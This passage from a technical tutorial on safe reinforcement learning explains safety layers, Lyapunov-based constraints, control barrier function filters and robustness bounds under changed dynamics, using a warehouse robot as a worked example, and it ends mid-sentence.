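With several signals, the layer computes a multiplier for each and applies only the largest correction. This is exact if at most one constraint is active at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable for an agent that avoids obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is closest. The formula also assumes that some action satisfies the constraints. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* extends the layer to several agents and adds a way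 to handle cases in which no such action exists.

### A robot near the edge of the zone

Suppose the warehouse robot is at position 0.5 in an aisle and the forklift zone begins at 0.6. The robot's position is the safety signal. The model has learned a sensitivity of 0.2, and the policy proposes an action of 1, which is full speed ahead.

The predicted position is $0.5+0.2\times1=0.7$, which is 0.1 too far. The multiplier is $0.1/0.2^2=2.5$, and the layer reduces the action to $1-2.5\times0.2=0.5$. The robot should then stop at 0.6.

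If the robot now carries a heavy load and coasts further, its true sensitivity may be 0.3. The same action then takes it to $0.5+0.3\times0.5=0.65$, inside the zone. The layer's calculation is correct except that it uses the wrong sensitivity.

At the next step the layer observes the position of 0.65 and moves the robot back with an action of $-0.25$. The robot again moves further than predicted and ends at 0.575. If the policy keeps proposing full speed, the next position is 0.6125, so the robot alternates between the two sides of the limit and the error halves at each step. If the true sensitivity were more than twice the learned one, the errors would grow until the actions reached their physical bounds. Observing the signal at every step therefore helps the layer recover from moderate errors, but only after the first violation.

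### Zero violations in four simulated tasks

Dalal and colleagues added the layer to deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm whose network outputs an action rather than action probabilities, and tested the combination on two kinds of task. In the first, the agent sets the velocity of a ball to follow a moving target along a line or in a cube. In the second, it steers a spaceship with thrusters between two parallel walls or inside a diamond formed by four walls. An episode ends when the ball or spaceship crosses the boundary.

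The agents with the safety layer had no violations in ten runs of each of the four tasks. Without it, many episodes ended in violations. Penalizing agents for approaching the walls still left a significant share of episodes ending in violations at each of the six distances tested, and the best distance varied from task to task with no clear pattern. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned a useful policy, because the others kept hitting the walls before they reached the target.

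The count of zero covers only evaluation episodes, which Dalal and colleagues ran one after each training episode. It excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that they used beforehand to train the safety model, and those could end in a violation. The safety layer began to correct the ball's movement 0.1 units from the boundary of a region one unit wide, and the spaceship's 0.05 units from the walls of a corridor one unit wide. This margin left room for inertia and would also absorb small prediction errors. The agents were tested in the same simulator that supplied the training data.

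Prediction accuracy alone was a poor guide to the layer's quality. When the experimenters held one random action fixed for a whole episode, instead of drawing a new one at each step, the model predicted more accurately on its data but the layer worked worse. The layer needs good predictions for a wide range of actions, including those an ordinary policy would rarely try.

An agent may also come to rely on the layer. *CBF-RL* (2025) found that a policy trained only with a safety filter performed markedly worse once the filter was removed, while policies trained with both a filter and a safety term in the reward could still reach the goal without the filter. In one spaceship task, the layer intervened less often as training went on, which suggests that the policy had learned to avoid the walls itself. Because a policy may not learn this, an engineer who trains with a layer should assume that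 the layer has to stay in place after deployment.

### Turning a total budget into local conditions

A safety layer suits a limit that applies at every moment, but it cannot easily spread a budget over a whole shift. For example, the warehouse robot is allowed an average of 10 steps per shift in the forklift zone. A layer that blocks every entry to the zone would rule out the shortcut altogether.

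Dividing the budget equally between time steps is also too strict. With a budget of 10 and shifts of up to 200 steps, no state could have more than a 5% chance of leading to a step in the zone. A robot already halfway across the zone would break this rule.

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a more flexible division. In control theory, a Lyapunov function is a quantity such as energy that a system keeps losing over time, which engineers use to prove that the system is stable. Here, the Lyapunov function $L(s)$ is the budget that remains when the agent is in state $s$. It is never negative, it is zero at the end of the episode, and its value in the starting state $s_0$ is at most the limit $d$. In every other state, a baseline policy that already meets the limit must satisfy

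$$C(s)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,L(s')\ \le\ L(s),$$

where $C(s)$ is the cost of being in the state. The immediate cost and the expected budget in the next state cannot add up to more than the current budget.

Any other policy that satisfies the same inequality in every state also meets the limit. Applying the inequality once shows that the starting budget $L(s_0)$ covers the first cost plus the expected budget after one step. Applying it again shows that $L(s_0)$ covers the first two expected costs plus the expected budget after two steps. The remaining budget is zero by the end of the episode, so $J_C(\pi)\le L(s_0)\le d$. An algorithm can therefore choose actions separately in each state without adding up the cost of whole trajectories.

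In the warehouse, suppose a robot on the shortcut leaves the zone with probability 0.05 at each step, so that a crossing takes 20 steps on average. The robot's budget is 20 in the zone, 10 at the junction where it chooses its route, and 0 on the detour. In the zone, the condition holds with equality, since $1+0.95\times20=20$. At the junction, a policy that takes the shortcut with probability $p$ must satisfy $20p\le10$. The local condition therefore allows any $p$ up to $1/2$, and $p=1/2$ gives the best policy from the earlier example.

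### Constructing the function

The baseline policy's own expected future cost satisfies the definition of a Lyapunov function, but it leaves no room for change. If the baseline always takes the detour, its expected cost at the junction is 0, and the local condition forbids the shortcut. Chow and colleagues therefore add a fictitious extra cost $\epsilon(s)\ge0$ to every state and use

$$L_\epsilon(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t C(s_t)+\epsilon(s_t)\ \Big|\ \pi_B,\ s\Big],$$

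where $\pi_B$ is the baseline policy and the sum runs to the end of the episode. The extra cost is an allowance, since a new policy may raise the expected cost in state $s$ by up to $\epsilon(s)$.

The allowances must fit within the baseline's unused budget. A linear programme maximises their sum subject to $L_\epsilon(s_0)\le d$, where $L_\epsilon(s_0)$ weights each allowance by the expected number of visits to its state. The exact solution puts the whole allowance on the state that the baseline visits least. A simpler choice gives every state the same allowance, equal to the unused budget divided by the expected episode length.

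How the algorithm distributes the allowance affects how fast it learns. If it gives the whole unused budget of 10 to the junction, which the robot visits once per shift, the probability of the shortcut can rise from 0 to 50% in a single update. If it spreads the same budget evenly over a shift of 100 steps, each state gets 0.1, and the probability can rise to only 0.5%. Later updates can raise it further because the algorithm recalculates the unused budget each time, but after 100 updates it is only about 32%.

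Safe policy iteration repeatedly computes the Lyapunov function for the current policy, finds the policy with the best expected reward among those that satisfy the local conditions, and makes that policy the next baseline. Chow and colleagues prove that if the first policy meets the limit, every later one does too, and that the reward never falls. The policies also converge if small regularising terms are added to both optimisation problems.

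The method is not guaranteed to find the best policy within the limit. A separate theorem shows that a suitable Lyapunov function allows an optimal policy if the baseline is close enough to one. But checking this condition requires an estimate of the baseline's distance from the optimal policy, which the algorithm does not have.

### What the proof assumes about the kernel

The argument depends on the transition kernel $P$ through the expected next budget in the local condition, the baseline's future cost, and the number of visits that limits the allowances. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) point out that the proofs in the earlier work require a finite CMDP with a known kernel.

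A small error in the kernel can add up over many steps. On the slippery warehouse floor, the robot leaves the zone with probability 0.04 instead of 0.05, so a crossing takes 25 steps on average. The left side of the condition in the zone becomes $1+0.96\times20=20.2$, which is 0.2 over the budget. Over an average crossing, this excess adds up to 5 extra steps, which is enough to put the coin-toss policy over its limit.

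A designer who knows that the probability of leaving the zone may be as low as 0.04 could build the Lyapunov function for that case. With a budget of 25 in the zone, the local condition at the junction caps the shortcut at 40%, as the robust constraint did earlier.

### Results in grid worlds and on a robot

Chow and colleagues first tested their methods on a grid of 625 cells. The agent had to reach a goal quickly while averaging no more than 5 steps on obstacles. Each move had a 5% chance of going in a random direction. With a known kernel, safe policy iteration met the limit and performed well at every obstacle density they tried, from 0 to 50%. Stricter surrogate methods, including the equal division of the budget, also met the limit but hardly improved on the starting policy. The Lagrangian method came close to the optimum in most settings but began to violate the limit as the obstacles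 became denser.

The next experiments replaced the known kernel with neural networks trained on sampled transitions. The starting policies were random and could be unsafe, but once the Lyapunov versions found a safe policy, all later policies in the run stayed safe. The Lagrangian versions violated the limit more often and depended heavily on their starting values. The proof does not cover these runs, because the networks only approximate the costs and the kernel.

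Continuous actions need a different method, because an algorithm cannot list every action in every state. The 2019 paper offers two. One projects the policy's parameters, and if every state has the same allowance and the conditions are averaged over sampled states, it leads to CPO's constraint. The other adds a safety layer to the policy. This layer has the same closed form as the one by Dalal and colleagues, but it limits how much an action may raise the expected future cost, rather than the signal at the next step. (The correction must again run against the gradient, although the paper prints it with a plus sign.)

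In simulated running and collecting tasks, both methods brought the cost below its limit quickly and kept it stable, while the Lagrangian method's cost oscillated around the limit. The safety layer often learned faster and had fewer violations than the parameter projection.

A robot navigation task was harder. The cost measured the energy of collisions, so the robot could touch a wall gently but not ram it. All the algorithms ended training with a cost above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, randomness in the task and an overly strict limit. When they moved the robot from a simulated space of 22 by 18 metres to one of 60 by 47 metres, success fell for every method as the goals became more distant. The Lyapunov methods still did better than the Lagrangian and unconstrained ones.

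They also ran the policy with the safety layer on a physical robot, which travelled 500 metres through an office and avoided both furniture and people. The robot wobbled in a way it had not in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor, which the training had not included. The wobble did no reported harm, but it shows that a difference in dynamics can affect the robot's behaviour even with a safety layer.

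### Filters that allow for model error

Recent work on safety filters deals with such differences by adding a bound on the prediction error. A safety filter is any component that checks the proposed actions of a policy while the system runs. Many filters use a control barrier function $h(s)$, which is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, give the simplest condition for discrete time steps as

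$$h(s')\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(s),\qquad 0<\alpha\le1.$$

The distance from danger, $h$, may shrink by at most a fraction $\alpha$ per step. For the robot near the forklift zone, $h$ is 0.6 minus its position. With $\alpha=1$, the filter only requires the next position to be at most 0.6, as the safety layer does. With $\alpha=0.5$, the robot at 0.5 may advance only to a predicted 0.55. The heavy load makes it overshoot to 0.575, which is still outside the zone.

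Slowing down in this way protects against a wrong sensitivity, but not against a steady push towards the zone, such as a sloping floor. A robust filter allows for such errors explicitly. If $\hat h(s,a)$ is the predicted value of $h$ after action $a$, and the true value can fall short of it by at most $w$, the filter requires

$$\hat h(s,a)-w\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(s).$$

The true next value is then at least $(1-\alpha)h(s)$. Every trajectory that starts in a safe state therefore stays safe at every step, as long as the error bound holds and the filter can always find an action that satisfies the condition.

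*Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) proves a guarantee of this type for a controller that adapts to an unknown system. Its filter evaluates safety on a reference model and includes a bound on the mismatch between that model and the real system. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns both the barrier function and the dynamics from data. It bounds the probability of leaving the safe set, and its barrier condition depends on the error in the learned model.

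A larger error bound protects against more kinds of change but leaves fewer actions. If the robot's sensitivity may be anywhere up to 0.3, a filter with $\alpha=1$ allows an action of at most one third at position 0.5. If the original sensitivity of 0.2 is still correct, the robot then reaches only 0.567. A wide enough bound may leave no acceptable action. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tries to limit this loss by searching for every state from which some policy can stay safe under all permitted disturbances. Robust barrier functions usually certify only some of those states.

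### When the true error exceeds the bound

The guarantee holds only under the conditions for which the designer chose the bound. If the robot's true sensitivity is 0.4 rather than at most 0.3, the action of one third moves it to 0.633, which is inside the zone.

The size of the violation depends on the excess error. If the prediction is wrong by up to $w+e$ instead of $w$, the filter's condition only implies

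$$h(s')\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(s)-e.$$

Over many steps, $h$ can fall to about $-e/\alpha$. An excess error of 0.01 can therefore take the robot 0.01 beyond the limit with $\alpha=1$, but 0.02 beyond it with $\alpha=0.5$, because the slower filter also corrects violations more slowly. This is related to input-to-state stability in control theory, under which a system's lasting deviation grows with the size of the disturbance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) applies this idea to learned controllers by including model error among the disturbances, which it assumes are bounded.

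But the violation stays this small only if the filter can still find an action that satisfies its condition after the system crosses the limit. A robot that slides forward faster than it can reverse has no such action, and its distance past the limit can keep growing. A small violation may also cause serious harm, since a few centimetres matter more at the top of a staircase than at the edge of a marked zone.

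In one test, *V-OCBF* (2025) added random noise to the actions of a simulated ground vehicle, up to 20% of the possible control action, and safety rates fell only mildly. This suggests that such filters can tolerate some inaccuracy. But the noise averaged zero, so errors in opposite directions could partly cancel, whereas a heavier load or a slippery floor shifts every step in the same direction.

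Some recent designs don't require the designer to know a bound on the disturbance. *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Xiao and Zhang, 2025) presents one version that needs no information about the disturbance, and *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (2025) creates a buffer zone near the edge of the safe set for the same purpose. Both still require the disturbance to be bounded. The evidence for their practical claims comes from simulations.

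### Estimating the error while the system runs

A fixed bound has to cover the worst conditions the system might meet, even if they rarely occur. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) uses data from the running system to reduce uncertainty about its parameters, so the filter can be less conservative. AL-Sunni and colleagues warn that in the standard form of such methods, the set of possible parameters shrinks as data accumulate and does not grow again, so it may exclude the correct values after a sudden change.

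Their own filter uses a fixed bank of possible models, for instance with different payloads or wind speeds. At each step, it retains every model whose total prediction error over the last few steps is within a tolerance of the smallest, and it accepts only actions that satisfy the barrier condition for all retained models. With zero tolerance it retains only the best-fitting models, and with a very large tolerance it retains the whole bank.

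The window of recent steps delays detection of a change. Suppose the bank contains sensitivities of 0.2 and 0.3, the window covers ten steps, and the robot picks up a heavy load that changes its sensitivity from 0.2 to 0.3. If its commands are all the same size, 0.2 fits the window better until at least half of the steps come after the change. A filter that relied only on the best fit would use the wrong sensitivity until then, while one with enough tolerance would also check 0.3.

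The safety theorem requires the retained set to include a model that does not overestimate safety under the true dynamics. It also requires a feasible action at every step and, when actions affect safety only after a delay, a condition on how the dynamics change. The required tolerance exists whenever the bank contains a suitable model, but the controller cannot calculate it, so AL-Sunni and colleagues choose it by experiment.

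A model meets the theorem's condition only if it is pessimistic about every available action. If the robot's true sensitivity is 0.25, a model that assumes 0.3 is pessimistic about moving forward but optimistic about reversing. Checking both 0.2 and 0.3 would cover both directions in practice, although neither model alone meets the condition.

In simulation, a quadrotor with an unknown payload flew through abrupt wind reversals. With the filter, it stayed safe and reached its goal from every random starting point. Other adaptive and robust filters achieved both in 0 to 88% of cases, but these percentages do not separate unsafe flights from safe ones that failed to reach the goal. The team also tested the filter on a small physical quadrotor and a model race car, with changing wind, payload and tyre friction.

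Other methods estimate the error statistically. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, infer hidden properties such as friction from recent transitions and add a safety margin by conformal prediction. The basic form of this technique sets the margin from past prediction errors. With 99 recorded errors and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. The next error stays within the margin at least 90% of the time if past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A sudden change in the dynamics breaks this assumption, so adaptive versions of the technique adjust the margin over time.

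Kwon and colleagues connect the prediction error to a bound on the average cost rate, so their theory doesn't guarantee that each action is safe. In their experiments, the method balanced reward and safety better than the alternatives, including under dynamics absent from training. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) similarly adjust the point at which a filter takes over from the policy. They describe the result as a soft guarantee. The adjusted threshold led to fewer violations than a fixed one, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

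In many robust methods, an adversary learns the most harmful disturbance, but a person decides which disturbances it can choose from. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) instead calibrates the permitted set from data. This helps when designers can't specify the physical disturbances in advance, but data collected before the environment changes may not be enough to predict how large the change will be.

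A filter can also stop the system when its predictions become too uncertain. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a filter that halts the robot if no available action keeps the estimated uncertainty below a threshold. The paper acknowledges that the filter cannot guarantee safety in all cases, because it relies on reinforcement learning and an imperfect model of the dynamics. Halting must also be safe. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, unless it is already in the forklift zone, but a quadrotor needs a controlled way to land.

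## Why a constraint met in training can fail in deployment

CPO, PCPO, CRPO and IPO all estimate a policy's cost return under the training kernel. We can bound how much this return changes under a different kernel and identify which part of the risk further training can reduce.

### How far the cost return can move

Take a fixed policy $\pi$, a training kernel $P$ and a deployment kernel $P'$. Suppose that the cost depends only on the state and action and lies between 0 and 1. Let $V_C(s)$ and $V'_C(s)$ be the expected future costs from state $s$ under $P$ and $P'$. Their difference is

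$$V'_C(s)-V_C(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(P'(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big)V'_C(s')+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big(V'_C(s')-V_C(s')\big)\Big].$$

The first sum is the effect of taking one step under the new kernel instead of the old one. The second is the same difference in future costs, one step later. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly replaces the second sum with one-step effects at all later states, which gives

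$$J_C(\pi,P')-J_C(\pi,P)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi_P,\,a\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(P'(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big)V'_C(s')\Big],$$

where $d^\pi_P$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state during training.

Suppose the total variation distance between the two kernels is at most $c$ for every state-action pair. At most a share $c$ of the probability then moves from some next states to others. Future costs lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bracket is at most $c/(1-\gamma)$, and

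$$\big|J_C(\pi,P')-J_C(\pi,P)\big|\le\frac{\gamma c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because the kernel can differ at every step, and the other because a single changed transition can affect every later step.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use a more general version, which they trace to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh (2002). They average the distance between the kernels over the state-action pairs the policy visits in simulation. They also account for a change in the starting states by adding the total variation distance between the two starting distributions, divided by $1-\gamma$.

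The simple bound is close to the true change when a fault is rare and permanent. Suppose a robot never breaks down in training, but in deployment it breaks down with probability $c$ at each step and then incurs a cost of 1 at every later step. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $c=0.001$, its expected cost rises from 0 to 0.0892, just under the bound of 0.09. So no smaller bound of this form could cover every environment.

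At high discount factors, however, even a small $c$ makes the bound exceed the largest possible cost return, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The bound exceeds this maximum when $c$ is greater than $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is about 0.11 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.01 at $\gamma=0.99$.

### What more training can reduce

CPO's Proposition 2 bounds the cost return of the next policy under the training kernel. Adding the deviation bound extends it to the deployment kernel:

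$$J_C(\pi_{k+1},P')\le d+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt{2\delta}\,\epsilon_C+c\Big).$$

The two error terms share a factor. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_C=0.1$, the training term is 1.27, and with $c=0.05$ the deviation term is 4.5. Making the trust region a hundred times smaller reduces the training term to 0.13 but leaves the deviation term at 4.5.

More samples reduce the sampling error, and more iterations reduce CRPO's convergence error. Both bring the algorithm closer to a policy whose cost is within the limit under $P$, but neither provides any more information about $P'$.

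The choice of policy still matters, because the exact formula weights each changed transition by how often the policy visits it. A policy that avoids the transitions that will change keeps the same cost return, even if $c$ is large. An algorithm can search for such a policy only if its designer has some idea of which transitions may change.

### A robot that drives fast or slowly

Suppose the warehouse robot can now choose between driving slowly and driving fast at each step. Driving fast earns a reward of 1, but with probability $q$ the robot skids into the forklift zone. It spends one step there, with a cost of 1 and no reward, and then returns to its lane. Driving slowly earns no reward and never leads into the zone. The robot starts in its lane, the discount factor is 0.9 and the limit $d$ on the cost return is 0.5.

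If the robot drives fast with probability $p$, it enters the zone with probability $pq$ at each step in its lane. The expected future cost is $V_L$ in the lane and $V_Z$ in the zone, and these satisfy

$$V_L=0.9\,\big[pq\,V_Z+(1-pq)\,V_L\big],\qquad V_Z=1+0.9\,V_L.$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$J_C=V_L=\frac{9pq}{1+0.9pq}.$$

The expected reward is $10p/(1+0.9pq)$, which rises with $p$. The best policy therefore drives fast as often as the limit allows. In training $q=0.10$, and the cost reaches exactly 0.5 at $p=0.585$. In deployment the floor is more slippery and $q=0.15$:

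| Probability of driving fast | Cost in training | Cost in deployment | Reward in training | Reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.19 | 9.17 | 8.81 |
| 0.585 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 5.56 | 5.42 |
| 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 3.77 | 3.70 |

The policy that was optimal in training exceeds the limit by 46% in deployment. Its reward falls by only 2%, so someone monitoring only the reward would hardly notice the change.

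A policy that drives fast with probability 0.39 meets the limit on both floors. Its cost in training is 0.34, so an engineer could obtain it by training with a limit of 0.34 instead of 0.5. It earns about a third less reward than the optimal policy in training, whether or not the floor is slippery.

### Where the bound loses accuracy

The kernels differ by 0.05 for the fast action and are otherwise identical. With $c=0.05$, the bound allows the cost return to change by up to 4.5, which is 19 times the actual change of 0.23.

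Most of this gap comes from the assumption about future costs. The bound allows one skid to add up to 10 to the future cost, as it could if the robot got stuck in the zone. The robot leaves after one step, so a skid adds only 0.93. The rest arises because the bound applies the difference of 0.05 at every step, but the robot drives fast for only 56% of its discounted time. Averaging the difference over the policy's visits, as Tangri and Calliess do, lowers the bound from 4.5 to 2.5.

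As and colleagues derive a bound for SPiDR that depends on the consequences of a transition as well as its probability. They replace total variation with the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far probability has to move between states. They multiply this distance by a constant $L_C$, the largest change in expected future cost per unit of distance between states. If the lane and the zone are one unit apart, $L_C$ is 0.93 and the bound is exactly 0.23.

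But $L_C$ refers to future costs in the real environment. As et al. acknowledge that $L_C$ and the distance between the kernels are unknown in advance and that estimating them takes real data. A tighter formula therefore still requires some knowledge of the deployment environment.

### Why the best policy has no margin

The robot's optimal policy is exactly at the limit, as is usual. If an optimal policy were below the limit and another policy could earn more reward by exceeding it, a mixture of their occupation measures with a small enough share of the second policy would still meet the limit and earn more than the first, so the first would not be optimal. Therefore, whenever the limit reduces the maximum reward a policy can earn, every optimal policy has a cost return of exactly $d$.

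Some changes in the kernel do no harm. If the skid probability fell to 0.05, the robot's cost would drop to 0.26. But when a policy's cost is already at the limit, any increase violates the constraint.

### What the training data cannot show

During training the agent sees only transitions from $P$. Its data and the policy it learns from them are the same whether $q$ will later be 0.05, 0.15 or 0.50, so no analysis of these data alone can distinguish the three cases.

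Some policies would meet the cost limit of 0.5 for any value of $q$. For example, a robot that drives fast with probability 0.058 stays within the limit even if every fast step ends in a skid, but only because the slow action is still safe. If both actions always led into the zone, every policy would have a cost of 4.74, and if the robot also could not leave the zone, the cost would be 9. No policy can meet the limit under such kernels, so no guarantee can cover every possible kernel here. Any useful guarantee has to exclude some kernels by assumption or use data from the deployment environment.

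### Why a multiplier does not help

Primal-dual methods have the same weakness, because they adjust the multiplier according to the cost return in training. On the training floor, the correct multiplier is 11.1, since each additional unit of cost yields the robot 11.1 units of reward. On the slippery floor, each additional unit of cost yields only 7.4. A multiplier of 11.1 would therefore discourage fast driving altogether there, but the robot has stopped learning by then and still follows the old policy.

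The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues is a partial exception because it keeps updating the multiplier while the agent acts. In this example, the multiplier would rise after too many skids, and the robot would drive slowly more often. But this correction would come only after the robot had exceeded the limit, and it would require measuring the cost reliably in deployment.

### Tightening the limit

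The training limit of 0.34 is an example of constraint tightening. The engineer replaces $d$ with $d-m$, where the margin $m$ is at least as large as the increase in cost expected in deployment. If the estimate of this increase is correct for every policy that training might produce, the final policy meets the original limit.

Researchers also use tightening for errors that arise in a single environment. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) considers utilities that must stay above zero and requires them to stay above a small positive number $\kappa$ during training. With finitely many states and actions, the method reaches zero violation and a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum using on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier result with zero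 violation needed $1/\varepsilon^5$. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Natural Policy* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2022) extends the idea to general policy classes, including neural networks, using on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples. Its reward guarantee includes an error for what the policy class cannot represent.

When a limit lowers the achievable reward, the margin in these methods must shrink as the required accuracy increases, because a fixed margin would keep the reward below the optimum. A margin for model deviation cannot shrink this way. The robot needs a margin of 0.16 for the slippery floor even with perfect knowledge of the dry floor.

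The general bound is usually too large to use as the margin. With a limit of 0.5 and $\gamma=0.9$, it leaves no budget once $c$ exceeds 0.0056. It therefore can't be used to allow for a rise in the skid probability from 0.100 to 0.106, although a much smaller margin would be enough. A practical margin has to come from knowledge of the task, such as measured friction on wet and dry floors. If that knowledge is wrong and $q$ rises to 0.20, the robot with the tightened limit has a cost of 0.66.

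A tighter training limit also applies equally to all policies, even if the change affects them differently. Suppose the robot can also drive at speed in a wide lane, which earns 0.9 per step and has a skid probability of 0.10 on both floors. With a training limit of 0.34, the robot still uses the original fast action, because that action earns more for the same cost in training. The robot then earns 3.70 on the slippery floor. An algorithm that checked the cost on both floors would instead use the wide lane with probability 0.585 and earn 5.0 within the original limit.

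SPiDR's penalty for differences between simulators' predictions works like a margin that varies with the policy. In a suitable set of simulators, the predictions would differ for the fast action but not for the wide lane.

### Early experiments on perturbed simulators

In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020), Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no one had yet investigated how a mismatched model affects whether an agent meets its constraints at test time. They used simulated tasks in which an agent balances a pole on a cart or controls a walking robot with two or four legs. The constraints included limits on joint speed and on the pole's speed near its balance point.

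One study trained a non-robust primal-dual agent on ten tasks until it met its constraint, then kept its policy fixed and changed a physical property such as the length of a pole. As the change grew, the reward fell and the constraint violation increased.

One experiment compared robust and non-robust agents on six tasks. During training, all the agents acted only in the unperturbed simulator for each task. For the robust agents, three perturbed versions of the simulator also computed a next state after each action, and the agents estimated future cost from the worst of these states. They could estimate future reward in the same way. All the agents were then tested on nine or ten other versions of each simulator.

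The next table shows results averaged over all test versions and tasks, with five random seeds. The maximum return is 1,000. Overshoot is the amount by which the average cost per step exceeds its limit, or zero if it doesn't. D4PG and DMPO are two standard algorithms for continuous actions.

| Worst case used for | D4PG: return | D4PG: overshoot | DMPO: return | DMPO: overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
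| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Using the worst case for cost reduced the overshoot by over a third, while using it for reward made little difference. Robustness did not lower the return on these tests, and the agents that used both worst cases had the highest. A fifth variant, tried only with D4PG, averaged the reward estimates over the perturbed simulators. Its overshoot was 0.12, and it tended to do worse than the fully robust agents when the perturbations were large.

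The average overshoot of even the best agents was still about as large as the limits, which were 0.115 in the cart tasks and 0.1 in the two-legged walking tasks that Mankowitz and colleagues describe in detail. The tests also favoured the robust agents by changing only what had varied in training. For example, an agent trained with several pole lengths was tested on new pole lengths, but not on a different kind of change.

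A multiplier may not reflect how well a policy will meet its constraint once the environment changes. In one task, where the length of a walker's thigh varied, the non-robust agents met the limit in the unperturbed simulator, and their multipliers quickly fell to zero. Their policies then did poorly on the constraint in a perturbed simulator. The agents that were robust to cost kept positive multipliers and met the limit in both simulators, but their costs were so far below it that Mankowitz and colleagues thought these agents might be too conservative.

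### An uncertainty set from sample counts

In the same year, Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, combined constraints with an uncertainty set estimated from data. For each state-action pair, their set contains every distribution over next states whose probabilities differ from the estimated ones by at most a total of

$$\psi_{s,a}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_{s,a}}\log\frac{|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}},$$

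where $n_{s,a}$ is the number of recorded transitions from the pair and $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the set misses the true kernel. (This $\delta$ is unrelated to the size of CPO's trust region.) The total variation distance is half of this sum.

For the robot with two states and two actions, 100 transitions per state-action pair and $\delta=0.1$ give a total variation distance of 0.16. The set therefore includes kernels in which slow driving leads into the zone with probability 0.16, even if this never happened in 100 trials. In the worst of these kernels, the robot also tends to stay in the zone, and a policy that always drives slowly has a cost of 1.43. No policy meets the limit of 0.5 over the whole set. Even the policy that always drives slowly would meet the limit only with about 820 transitions per pair.

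An uncertainty set that covers only the error in estimating a fixed transition kernel shrinks as data accumulate. It doesn't account for a floor that becomes slippery after data collection ends. In that case, more data from before the change shrink the set around the wrong kernel.

The algorithm of Russel and colleagues also simplifies the robust constraint. It simulates one kernel and evaluates both the objective and the constraint on it, instead of using a separate worst-case kernel for each. As printed, the algorithm selects this kernel based on the objective, so the multiplier may respond to a constraint cost below the true worst case.

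They tested the method on one problem, in which an agent orders stock to meet random demand. They compared the distributions of returns but gave no figures for constraint violations, so the experiment offers little evidence about safety. Sun and colleagues call both 2020 methods heuristic because each method estimates the worst case and then improves the policy with an ordinary update. The worst-case transition kernel changes with the policy, so an update that ignores this may not improve the worst-case result.

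### Newer tests with changed dynamics

More recent benchmarks make it easier to test such changes systematically. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) is a collection of simulated tasks, some with safety constraints, in which researchers can disturb the agent's observations, rewards and actions, as well as the environment's dynamics. The disturbances can be random or adversarial. Researchers can therefore separate a change in the transition kernel from other sources of error, such as a noisy sensor.

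As and colleagues compared SPiDR with ordinary training and domain randomisation on six simulated tasks, training policies in one simulator and testing them in another. Policies from ordinary training and domain randomisation failed to meet the limits across the tasks, while SPiDR met the limit in all six. SPiDR was also the only method to meet the limit in a car-racing task where the training simulator left out some effects present in the test simulator.

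On the two physical robots, too, domain randomisation met the constraints in simulation but violated them on the hardware. As and colleagues mostly used CRPO or a simple primal-dual method. When they repeated the comparison on the four-legged robot with PPO and a primal-dual method, domain randomisation again met the constraints only in simulation, so the failure does not depend on one particular algorithm.

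### Testing a policy with data from deployment

If a safe policy already runs in the deployment environment, its data can show whether a new policy would be safe there. Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, uses the existing policy's trajectories to estimate the real cost of a candidate policy trained in simulation.

The estimate reweights each recorded cost by how much more or less likely the candidate was to take the actions leading up to it:

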